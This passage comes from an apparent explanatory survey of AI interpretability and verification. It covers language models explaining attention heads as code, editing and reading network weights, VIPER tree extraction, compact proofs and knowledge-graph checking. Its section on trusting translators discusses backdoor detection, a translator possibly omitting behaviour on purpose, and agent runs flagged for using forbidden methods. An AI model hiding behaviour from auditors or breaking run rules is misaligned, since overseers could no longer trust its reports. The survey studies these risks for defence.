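where Â is the program's table. Suppose a head's rows for three tokens are (1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and a program puts all the weight on the first token. The smaller numbers add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.2 + 1.3 = 3.5, so the overlap is 71%. The program has put 2.5 of the 3 units of weight in the right place, or 83%, so overlap is a stricter measure than the share of weight it gets right.

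| Model | Heads | Mean overlap, program written for the head | Mean overlap, best program in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 46% | 69% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 28% | 74% |
| Llama 3B | 672 | – | 79% |

An appendix gives lower means for the last column, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fourth model, BERT, has the worst fit. Its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

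For 96% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Claude was therefore poor at explaining a particular head from examples, and most of the success came from testing many programs on each head.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that overlap rises with model size because heads in larger models are more specialized. But having more heads also means having a larger library of programs to choose from. This may explain much of the rise, since the programs written for TinyLlama's own heads fit worse than those written for GPT-2's.

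### Running the code inside the network

A program can have a high overlap and still fail to reproduce what the rest of the network uses from the head. To test this, Hayes and colleagues replace the head's table with the program's while the model is running and measure the change in perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives the actual next tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4, the same as if four tokens were equally likely.

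They report that replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raises perplexity by 16%, for example from 10 to 11.6. They plot a separate curve for each model but state only this one figure. Perplexity rises slowly and steadily on these curves as programs replace more heads. By contrast, replacing just 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional rule raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%.

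The 16% figure applies to the easiest quarter of the heads, because Hayes and colleagues replace the heads with the highest overlap first. Across pairs of heads and programs, lower overlap went with higher perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. The test text also came from TinyStories, the source of the examples that Claude saw, so perplexity could rise more on legal contracts or computer code.

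They also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Accuracy did not drop significantly until more than 30% or 40% of the heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads. Each set had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. A rise in perplexity also shows that the model's predictions have changed, even if its multiple-choice answers have not.

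As a control, Hayes and colleagues gave the heads programs from the wrong category. With a quarter of the heads replaced, TinyLlama scored 25.5% on two of the science sets, where guessing gives about 25%, so the choice of program clearly matters. But a wrong program can do damage by bringing in information that the head would normally ignore, so the control doesn't show that the original head was doing anything useful. Earlier researchers found that many heads can be deleted, and Hayes and colleagues say that the small gains they saw in some models when few heads were replaced may have a similar cause.

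### What remains neural

The program determines only which positions a head attends to. The head copies a list of numbers called a value from those positions, and trained weights still compute that value from the hidden state. The MLP layers and all the other heads are unchanged.

The code explains only part of what a head does. Suppose a program in the tenth layer makes each verb attend to its subject. By that layer, the hidden state at the subject's position also contains information that earlier heads brought from other words. The code therefore shows which position the head reads but not which information it takes from there.

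The program also takes only the text as input, whereas a real head computes its attention pattern from hidden states. If a head changed its pattern when the model inferred that a user was a child, a program could imitate it only by inferring the same thing from the text.

### Which heads were easy to replace

Many of the best-fitting programs are simple. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the heads match programs that put most of their attention weight on the first token, particularly in the early layers. Programs based on grammar are more common in the middle layers. Llama 3B's heads match the same small set of programs at almost every depth.

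First-token heads are probably the least interesting for an auditor. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token's hidden state doesn't depend on any later token. A head that attends only to the first token therefore adds the same numbers at every position, whatever text follows. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head puts them on the first token when there is no useful information to copy from the others.

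Real heads rarely put all their weight on the first token, and only the rest of the weight can carry information about later words. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and 10% on words that signal danger, a first-token program has an overlap of about 82%, which is above the average for all three models in the table. Yet the program misses everything the head contributes about the text. Hayes and colleagues warn that their categories can hide such differences, and note that in many of the Llama cases the head attends mainly to the first token but occasionally does something else.

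An auditor would be most interested in those occasions. Running a head and its program side by side could help to find them by flagging the texts on which the two disagree. The auditor would also need to examine the heads with no good program, since a substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60%.

### Reading and editing raw weights

Hayes and colleagues showed Claude what each head does, but not its weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights themselves. The Breakout network that language models later turned back into Python came from these MIT experiments. Astra also identified, repaired and wrote other networks without gradient descent, the usual method of training by many small corrections.

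*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the experiments by how much testing supports each result, and *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what Astra could use in each experiment.

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Many trials** | | |
| Improve a small language model at mathematics | Python, 50 batches of runs | 7.9% → 48.1% on MATH-500 |
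| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | Raw weights, one recorded failure | 0 of 256 → 1,024 of 1,024 attempts |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's rules and code | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network, over 1,000 games each |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | Python, 50 runs | Won 81–84% of games against two small trained networks |
| **A few examples** | | |
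| Name the game a network plays | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Say which of two language models is sycophantic | Python, no runs | 0 of 4 |
| The same, also seeing attention patterns | Python, up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |

Even in the upper half of the table, most results come from one network or one edit per task, which the researchers tested many times. The trained Breakout opponent was also probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a score of about 679 for a tuned version of the same training method, though possibly under different conditions.

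Writing a network also seems to depend on having a program to encode. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%, and a trained network of the same size reached 97%.

### The edit that stopped the loops

The mathematics result attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats the same lines until it reaches the length limit, and 93% of its answers to the MATH-500 problems reach that limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the repair from Astra's logs.

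Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one looping and one productive in each pair, and ran the model on them. It subtracted the average hidden state for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones, which gave a direction u that marks looping. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed columns of numbers. Astra changed each selected column w to

w − α(u · w)u.

The product u · w measures how strongly the column pushes towards looping. If the product is 2, setting α = 1 reduces it to 0, and setting α = 6 changes it to −10, a push away from looping. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 weights, so this changes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

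The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on an instruction-following test. The choice of direction mattered, since removing u gave 33% accuracy on practice problems and removing a random direction gave 12.5%.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model mathematics. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier adds that each budget was tried once and that more runs did not always help. After an attempt with 25 batches, Qwen scored 14.1% on MATH-500, and its instruction-following score was lower than after an attempt with 10 batches.

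Astra found the repair by running the model repeatedly, not just by reading its weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the attempt took 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour outage. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, which researchers already used, and note that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same.

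Barry's own experiment supports this view. He used a standard optimisation method to choose the columns and the size of each change, and matched Astra's accuracy while changing only an eighth as many weights. A version that also found the direction without a language model did nearly as well, though both versions kept Astra's choice of layers.

Later tests suggest that such edits are fragile. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that edits which teach a model a task from 16 examples usually leave its general language ability intact but don't work when the prompt is reworded. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested five models on 42 tasks involving weights. The best agents were good at reading small networks and writing new ones, but poor at repairing language models. The Claude models did no better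 than chance at distinguishing impossible edits from difficult ones.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong names

Reading weights matters more to an auditor than editing them. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights of small image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model received every weight as text, but no tools or class names.

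Claude correctly worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It also noticed that the output weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, split the ten classes into vehicles and animals, and it named the dataset.

Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Claude still found the group in its new place, but it named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also said that three networks trained on pictures of fast food were trained on CIFAR-10, and it described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a network for animal photographs. It called one output "frog", although a feature that favours that output responds most strongly to trees.

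This is a grounding failure by the translator. Claude found real structure in the numbers but took the names from datasets it already knew. An auditor who knew only that Claude's arithmetic was correct might well have believed the names. Most of these results come from single runs of one model.

### Trusting an opaque translator

Claude and Astra are themselves neural networks that nobody can read, so an auditor who uses one to explain another model needs a reason to trust the explanation more than the model it describes.

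An auditor can test an explanation written as executable code without trusting its author. Hayes and colleagues ran the programs Claude wrote for TinyLlama's heads and found an average overlap of only 28%. The Qwen edit is similar, because the result is a short formula that Barry could recompute and improve without knowing what went on inside Astra.

Mistakes in a written explanation are easier to miss, even when the verdict is right. In Goworek and colleagues' poisoning test, Astra gave the same reason each time it identified the model poisoned throughout training. A few rare tokens had trained input weights in that model but not in the clean one, and Astra took them for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish the model had learned to write, so blocking them would have left the real trigger working. In a harder test, where one of two small add-ons to a model contained a backdoor,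 Astra chose correctly in 30 of 64 runs, no better than chance, and never identified the backdoor's keyword or what the keyword did.

Code doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs into types by having a language model group their written descriptions, but running a program doesn't test its comments. Claude could also use spaCy, a language-processing library. Its standard English parser is a trained neural network, so a program that relies on that parser still has a neural part.

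The choice of test texts matters even more. A random sample will probably miss a very rare behaviour that the translator left out of the program, whether by mistake or on purpose. The auditor should therefore choose the texts after the translator has submitted the program, and include unusual ones that an attacker might use.

Checking how the translator worked is harder. Marasini and colleagues calculate scores from a log of each run instead of the agent's own report. Their automated checks flagged 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38 for possible violations, such as using forbidden training methods. No person had reviewed the flagged runs by the time of publication. Goworek and colleagues told their agents not to run the Breakout network but didn't enforce this, and relied on another agent to confirm afterwards that they had obeyed. If an agent had run the network, the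 claim that language models can read weights would be weaker, but the resulting Python would be no less accurate, provided the agents had not seen the game states used to test it.

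## Proofs built on an extracted program

Proof tools can handle short programs much better than networks, so some researchers want to run the extracted program in place of the network. The proof then covers the system in use, and the program doesn't have to be faithful to the network as long as it does the job well enough. Others keep the network and prove a limit on how badly it can perform, using the extracted program as a guide. Their proofs have to account for everything in the network that the program leaves out.

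### The case for replacing the network

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for replacing networks with extracted programs. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well. Training can adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such direction to follow. After training, a network no longer has this advantage and is just one of many ways to run a computation. They conclude that developers could then translate what it has learned into ordinary code without losing performance.

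In their plan, a network first discovers an algorithm, and people write a specification with help from AI. An AI system then turns the algorithm into code, either by explaining its own knowledge or by analysing another network's weights. Finally, an AI system proves that the code meets the specification. Computers that control dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers, would run only code that came with a valid proof.

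The strongest part of the argument is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Metamath checker written in about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the code and the proof. However intelligent it is, it can't get a correct checker to accept a false theorem. This removes the need to trust an opaque translator, at least for properties that someone can state formally.

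Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to controlling AI systems that surpass people. They reason from one of Gödel's theorems that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to find, so a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it. They accept that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but reply that an adversary can manipulate any weaker evidence.

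Little evidence so far supports the claim that a network can be translated into a program without losing performance. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a transformer, for example, made more mistakes than the network. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace language models because their inner workings look too messy to verify, but that messiness could also prevent anyone from translating them.

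### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers to set out a wider framework, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In this framework, a safety guarantee has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
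- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate genetic sequences to disease, and the specification would require the machine to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen. The verifier would show that the risk from any accepted sequence stays below a stated limit.

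Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For verifiers, informal testing is level 1, a proven limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. They consider only levels 8 and above strong enough. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models derived from the laws of physics.

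They argue against relying on tests because tests miss what the testers don't look for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Explicit assumptions also have a political benefit, because regulators and the public can dispute them.

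The framework doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system, since a verifier can check its outputs one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues treat extraction as an alternative, in which researchers turn the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) into a readable form and prove properties of the result. They suspect that this will often be harder than writing a world model. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

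### VIPER: from a network to a decision tree

For some simple games and control tasks, researchers have carried out the whole process of extraction, proof and replacement. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained policy into a decision tree. Each branching point, or node, tests a condition, such as whether the ball's horizontal position is below 12, and each leaf at the end of a branch specifies an action.

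VIPER trains the tree to imitate the network:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records every state that occurs and the network's action in it.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these examples.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each state that the tree reaches. These examples join the earlier ones.
4. VIPER trains a new tree on the enlarged collection, repeats the process many times and keeps the best tree.

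The third step matters because a slightly wrong tree drifts into situations the network never reaches, so it needs examples of how to recover.

VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake loses the most reward. The network's training provides an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. VIPER selects examples in proportion to the gap between the value of following the network's policy and the value of the worst action. Suppose following the policy is worth 10 points in each of two states. In the first, the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move is worth 0, so the gap is 10. In the second, the ball is far away and the worst move is worth 9.5, so the gap is 0.5. The first state therefore appears 20 times as often in the training data. This weighting keeps the trees small. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the Atari game Pong perfectly,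 while the same kind of imitation without the weighting needed 7,967.

The table shows what Bastani and colleagues then proved.

| Task | Tree | Property proved | Model of the dynamics | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | The action stays the same for all small changes to five chosen states | None | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong, after a repair | About 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Exact | Under 5 seconds |
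| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten time steps | Linear approximation | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | The system returns to rest from any start in a small region | Polynomial approximation | 3.9 seconds |

In Atari Pong, they couldn't prove that the tree wins because they had no mathematical model of the game. They could only prove that small changes in the state don't change the tree's action, and the permitted size of the change varied from 0.5 to 2.8 units. They also trained a network on the same kind of state and tested it with Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks directly. Of the five states tested, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four and failed to finish the fifth in an hour.

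### A perfect player that could lose

The simplified version of Pong has one player, with a wall in place of the opponent. Its state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. The extracted tree scored perfectly in 50 games. By the 3/*n* rule, that only rules out a loss rate above about 6%.

Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so it can travel from the top to the bottom and back within 40 steps. They therefore tried to prove that any ball starting in the upper half returns to the upper half within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again, and the game never ends.

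To check this, they wrote a formula describing a game in which the claim fails. In that game, the ball starts in the upper half, the ball and the tree follow their rules for 40 steps, and the ball never comes back. The solver Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the formula and either finds a losing game or proves that none exists. This is feasible because the ball's motion and the tree's actions follow linear rules within each region of the state space.

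Z3 found a game that the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network doesn't lose then, so imitation had introduced the fault. An auditor who used the tree to describe the network would have reported a weakness that the network doesn't have. The network may have other weaknesses, since Bastani and colleagues had no way to search it for losing games.

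They found two repairs. One adds a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problematic region, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. The first repair is a good example of the benefit that advocates of symbolic methods promise, because people read the rules, corrected one by hand, and had a solver confirm that the correction was sufficient. Only designers who control the equipment as well as the policy can lengthen the paddle.

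### Balancing a pole

In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed (*MoËT*, 2019, a later extension of VIPER). In the standard version, an attempt fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre, and succeeds if it lasts 200 steps.

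A tree with a single question and two leaves earned a perfect score, but the safety proof covers only ten steps and replaces the true equations of motion with linear ones. Bastani and colleagues reasonably say that the linear equations are accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof doesn't account for the error they introduce.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the controller is stable, meaning that the system settles back to rest after a small disturbance. The proof failed because the tree was not stable, and neither was the network. Both had perfect scores, but the score required only that the pole not fall. They had to train a new tree to imitate a controller from classical control theory, and they could then prove that this tree was stable near the upright position.

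### What the tree's proof covers

These guarantees apply to the tree, so a user benefits from them only by running the tree instead of the network. This doesn't reduce performance when the tree plays perfectly, but harder tasks require larger trees, which may perform somewhat worse than the network. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree. Better methods may help, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

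A larger limitation is that each tree took symbols as input. The network that played Atari Pong worked from images, but its tree received positions and velocities that Bastani and colleagues had extracted from those images. A real robot would need another component, probably a network, to estimate these numbers from camera images, and the proof wouldn't cover that component's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues consider a symbolic state a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems. It is reasonable for a robot arm with position sensors, but nobody has a comparable list of variables for a conversation with a language model.

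The Pong results also show that extraction doesn't remove the need for a world model. The tree alone is enough to prove that it moves the paddle left in given states, but proving that the ball never gets past the paddle also requires a model of how the game works.

### Compact proofs: keeping the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove properties of the trained network itself. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of sequences.

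The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. Gross and colleagues could do this for sequences of four numbers, since there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. But each additional number multiplies the count by 64, so there would be about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers, too many for any computer to check. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network works.

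Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 40, 40, 40, practically all the weight goes to the 50. In 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the weight. The network also has a direct path from the last number to the output, but this has little effect.

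Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number b from a network's weights. The second is a theorem, proved on paper, that b is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The theorem needs proving only once, and the program can then run on each of the 151 networks. The length of a proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

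The explanation of the network determines how the program groups the inputs and what it ignores. If the explanation is wrong, b comes out low but is still a valid lower bound, a protection that match accuracy does not offer.

### The price of a shorter proof

The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy for some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
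|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with an averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is named for the number of operations it needs, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. For the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7, this means roughly that if the network answers correctly when 12 fills both middle places and when 31 fills both, it must also answer correctly when 12 fills one and 31 fills the other. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 of these, and the proof requires about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence.

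Still shorter proofs can't go through those combinations, so they find the worst case for each part of the network separately and add the results, although the worst cases may never occur together. Suppose one part adds 0 to the score for the right answer when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even. Another part adds between 9 and 11 when that number is odd and between −1 and 1 when it is even. The total is never below 9, but adding the separate worst cases gives 0 + (−1) = −1, so the proof has to count the answer as possibly wrong.

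The averaging trick fixes this by moving the second part's average for odd and even numbers into the first part. The first part then adds 10 in both cases, and only the variation of 1 remains in the second. The worst total is now 10 − 1 = 9. In the actual proofs, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Sampling is a better way to measure average accuracy. A test on 100,000 random sequences would determine it to within about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the cubic proof leaves nearly five points uncertain. But the proof works case by case, so unlike a sampling bound, it also identifies particular sequences on which the network is certain to be right. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross adds that it is easy to give dangerous cases more weight or prove a limit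 on the number of failures, although the resulting guarantees may be much weaker.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of the network that seems to do nothing. The attention head's scores form a table with a row and a column for each of the 64 numbers. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like random noise, and Gross tells Filan that removing it probably makes the network slightly more accurate. But a proof about the original network has to show that the noise never changes the answer.

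Suppose the leftover part consists of 1,000 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. If they all had the same sign, the magnitude would be 10. A proof has to use 10 as the bound unless that case can be ruled out, and the obvious way to rule it out is to add up the terms for every input, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid.

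The problem gets worse when several matrices are multiplied. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor of the attention table separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. In another proof, they simplified the direct path from the last number to the output. The guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003% with a crude limit on what was left over, but a more careful limit raised it to 63%.

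Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, more ingenuity would not remove the difficulty. One response, used in projects Gross describes, is to fine-tune the network to suppress the noise, so that less of it needs bounding. Another is to check a random selection of the leftover terms, which would give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

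### Extensions to other networks

Later work applies the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine symmetry operations, such as two ways of shuffling four objects. Several researchers had already explained how these networks work. The paper compares the explanations by turning each into a proof, and its own new explanation gave higher guaranteed accuracy with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations in general, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. For small networks, grading explanations may be a more practical use of compact proofs than guaranteeing safety.

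The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP layers, which contain most of the weights in many larger models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLP in a network that adds numbers as on a clock face. It interprets the neurons as approximating an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve. The aim is a proof that requires computation proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than to their product, as running every input does.

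*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) moves on to language models, starting with one of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers at once with a single list of features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody has to write a new one for each task. The proof treats the crosscoder as a perfect description and then bounds its error layer by layer:

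error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. For the whole model, the resulting guarantee is worthless. Within a single MLP layer, it still carries some information.

Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the proof treats them one at a time. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description, and to 80% with about 20% more error. These changes should make proofs easier, but not yet enough to cover the whole model.

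*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies how far a readable stand-in for one layer can differ from the layer itself when someone rewords a sentence, which is less than a proof of performance. The stand-ins include sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using features that people can name. Such a guarantee would help auditors, because rewording can mislead them. In the paper's example, a request about growing a pathogen culture activates features for pathogens, but after a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture.

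Replacing one word with a synonym changed many features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about 8 or 9 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features stayed in the top 20. Some of this change comes from GPT-2 rather than the stand-in, since the same kind of rewording changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time.

For GPT-2's first layer, Ladner and Althoff proved that the typical error in any single number of the hidden state is below 1, which is about as much as rewording changes the hidden state. The proven error bounds are much larger in later layers. Actual rewordings also produced larger errors there, so the looseness of the proofs isn't the only reason. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind cut the certified error by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature survives every rewording in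 the set.

Their guarantees also start in the middle of the network. The verifier can't follow a set of sentences through all the earlier layers, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate set of hidden states at each layer from reworded examples. A rewording they didn't include could produce a hidden state outside that set.

### What AI provers make cheaper

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their proposal, the best automatic system they cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in the Metamath collection. They predicted that AI would soon surpass people at proving theorems and verifying code. AI systems have since learned to write machine-checked proofs of major research results, so this part of the proposal looks much more realistic than it did in 2023. Nobody seems to have measured how much easier these systems make it to prove things about neural networks.

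Capable AI provers should considerably reduce some of the work. Gross and colleagues devised their strategies by hand and proved the theorems on paper. An AI prover could search for new strategies and put the theorems into a form that a computer can check. It could also help with programs like VIPER's trees, where what remains is to find a suitable argument, such as the one about balls returning to the upper half of the screen.

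But a compact proof is one that can be checked quickly, and a better prover can't find a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists. If the only way to show that a network's noise cancels is to compute the noise for nearly every input, the proof will be too long to check, however quickly AI finds it. Gross tells Filan that he doesn't expect useful proofs about today's deployed models unless developers retrain them for the purpose. For systems where the stakes justify that expense, he expects a lot of difficult work but sees no fundamental obstacle.

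### Does the proof apply to the real world?

Critics also doubt that a complete proof would make an AI system safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI system will keep its original goals, except for an imaginary design that needs infeasible computing power. Another researcher quoted there argues that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

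Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is 99% after ten steps but only 37% after a thousand. They therefore suggest approving a system for short periods, monitoring whether the world model's predictions come true, and switching to a simple backup if they don't. They also argue that current physical theories are accurate enough under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can forbid the system from leaving those conditions. They accept that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

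They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system's knowledge of the world may be as unreadable as its policy. The system also needs to predict only the outcome of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose. Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

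The specification is a separate problem, because nobody knows how to define "harm" formally. Developers can substitute something measurable, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system may satisfy the substitute while violating its purpose. They note that other approaches to AI safety also need to state what a system should do. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They would also allow specifications that rely on a network to recognise concepts such as "pedestrian", though the guarantee would then depend on how well that network grounds those concepts.

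Gross instead argues that a weak specification can rule out a great deal. For example, a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attacks that let someone run any code on the browser, because such an attacker could make it print. The argument depends on the attack being able to cause the forbidden event. A proof that a language model never outputs a bomb recipe wouldn't rule out subtle deception, because a model can deceive without outputting one.

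Some useful properties are much easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. These proofs would concern ordinary software and hardware around the AI system, so they would not require extracting anything from a network.

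## Checking answers against knowledge graphs and written rules

A checker can also test each answer as the network produces it, without examining the network itself. It compares the answer, or the reasoning written alongside it, with recorded facts or rules. The facts usually come from a knowledge graph, and the rules from a written policy that developers translate into logic.

### Facts as a graph

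A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Niall Ferguson, child, Thomas Ferguson). Facts that share a person, place or thing form paths. If the graph also contains (Thomas Ferguson, parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali), a two-step path leads from Niall Ferguson to Ayaan Hirsi Ali.

Many systems look up facts in a graph and add them to a language model's prompt. The model can still ignore the facts, misquote them or invent others. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents the model from inventing one part of its output, the path through the graph that it cites as its reasoning. The paper uses 8.3 million facts about 2.6 million people, places and things from Freebase, a public graph that Google closed to new edits in 2015.

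### Keeping the model on the graph

The method has five steps:

1. Software identifies the people, places or things named in the question and collects every path of up to two facts that starts from them.
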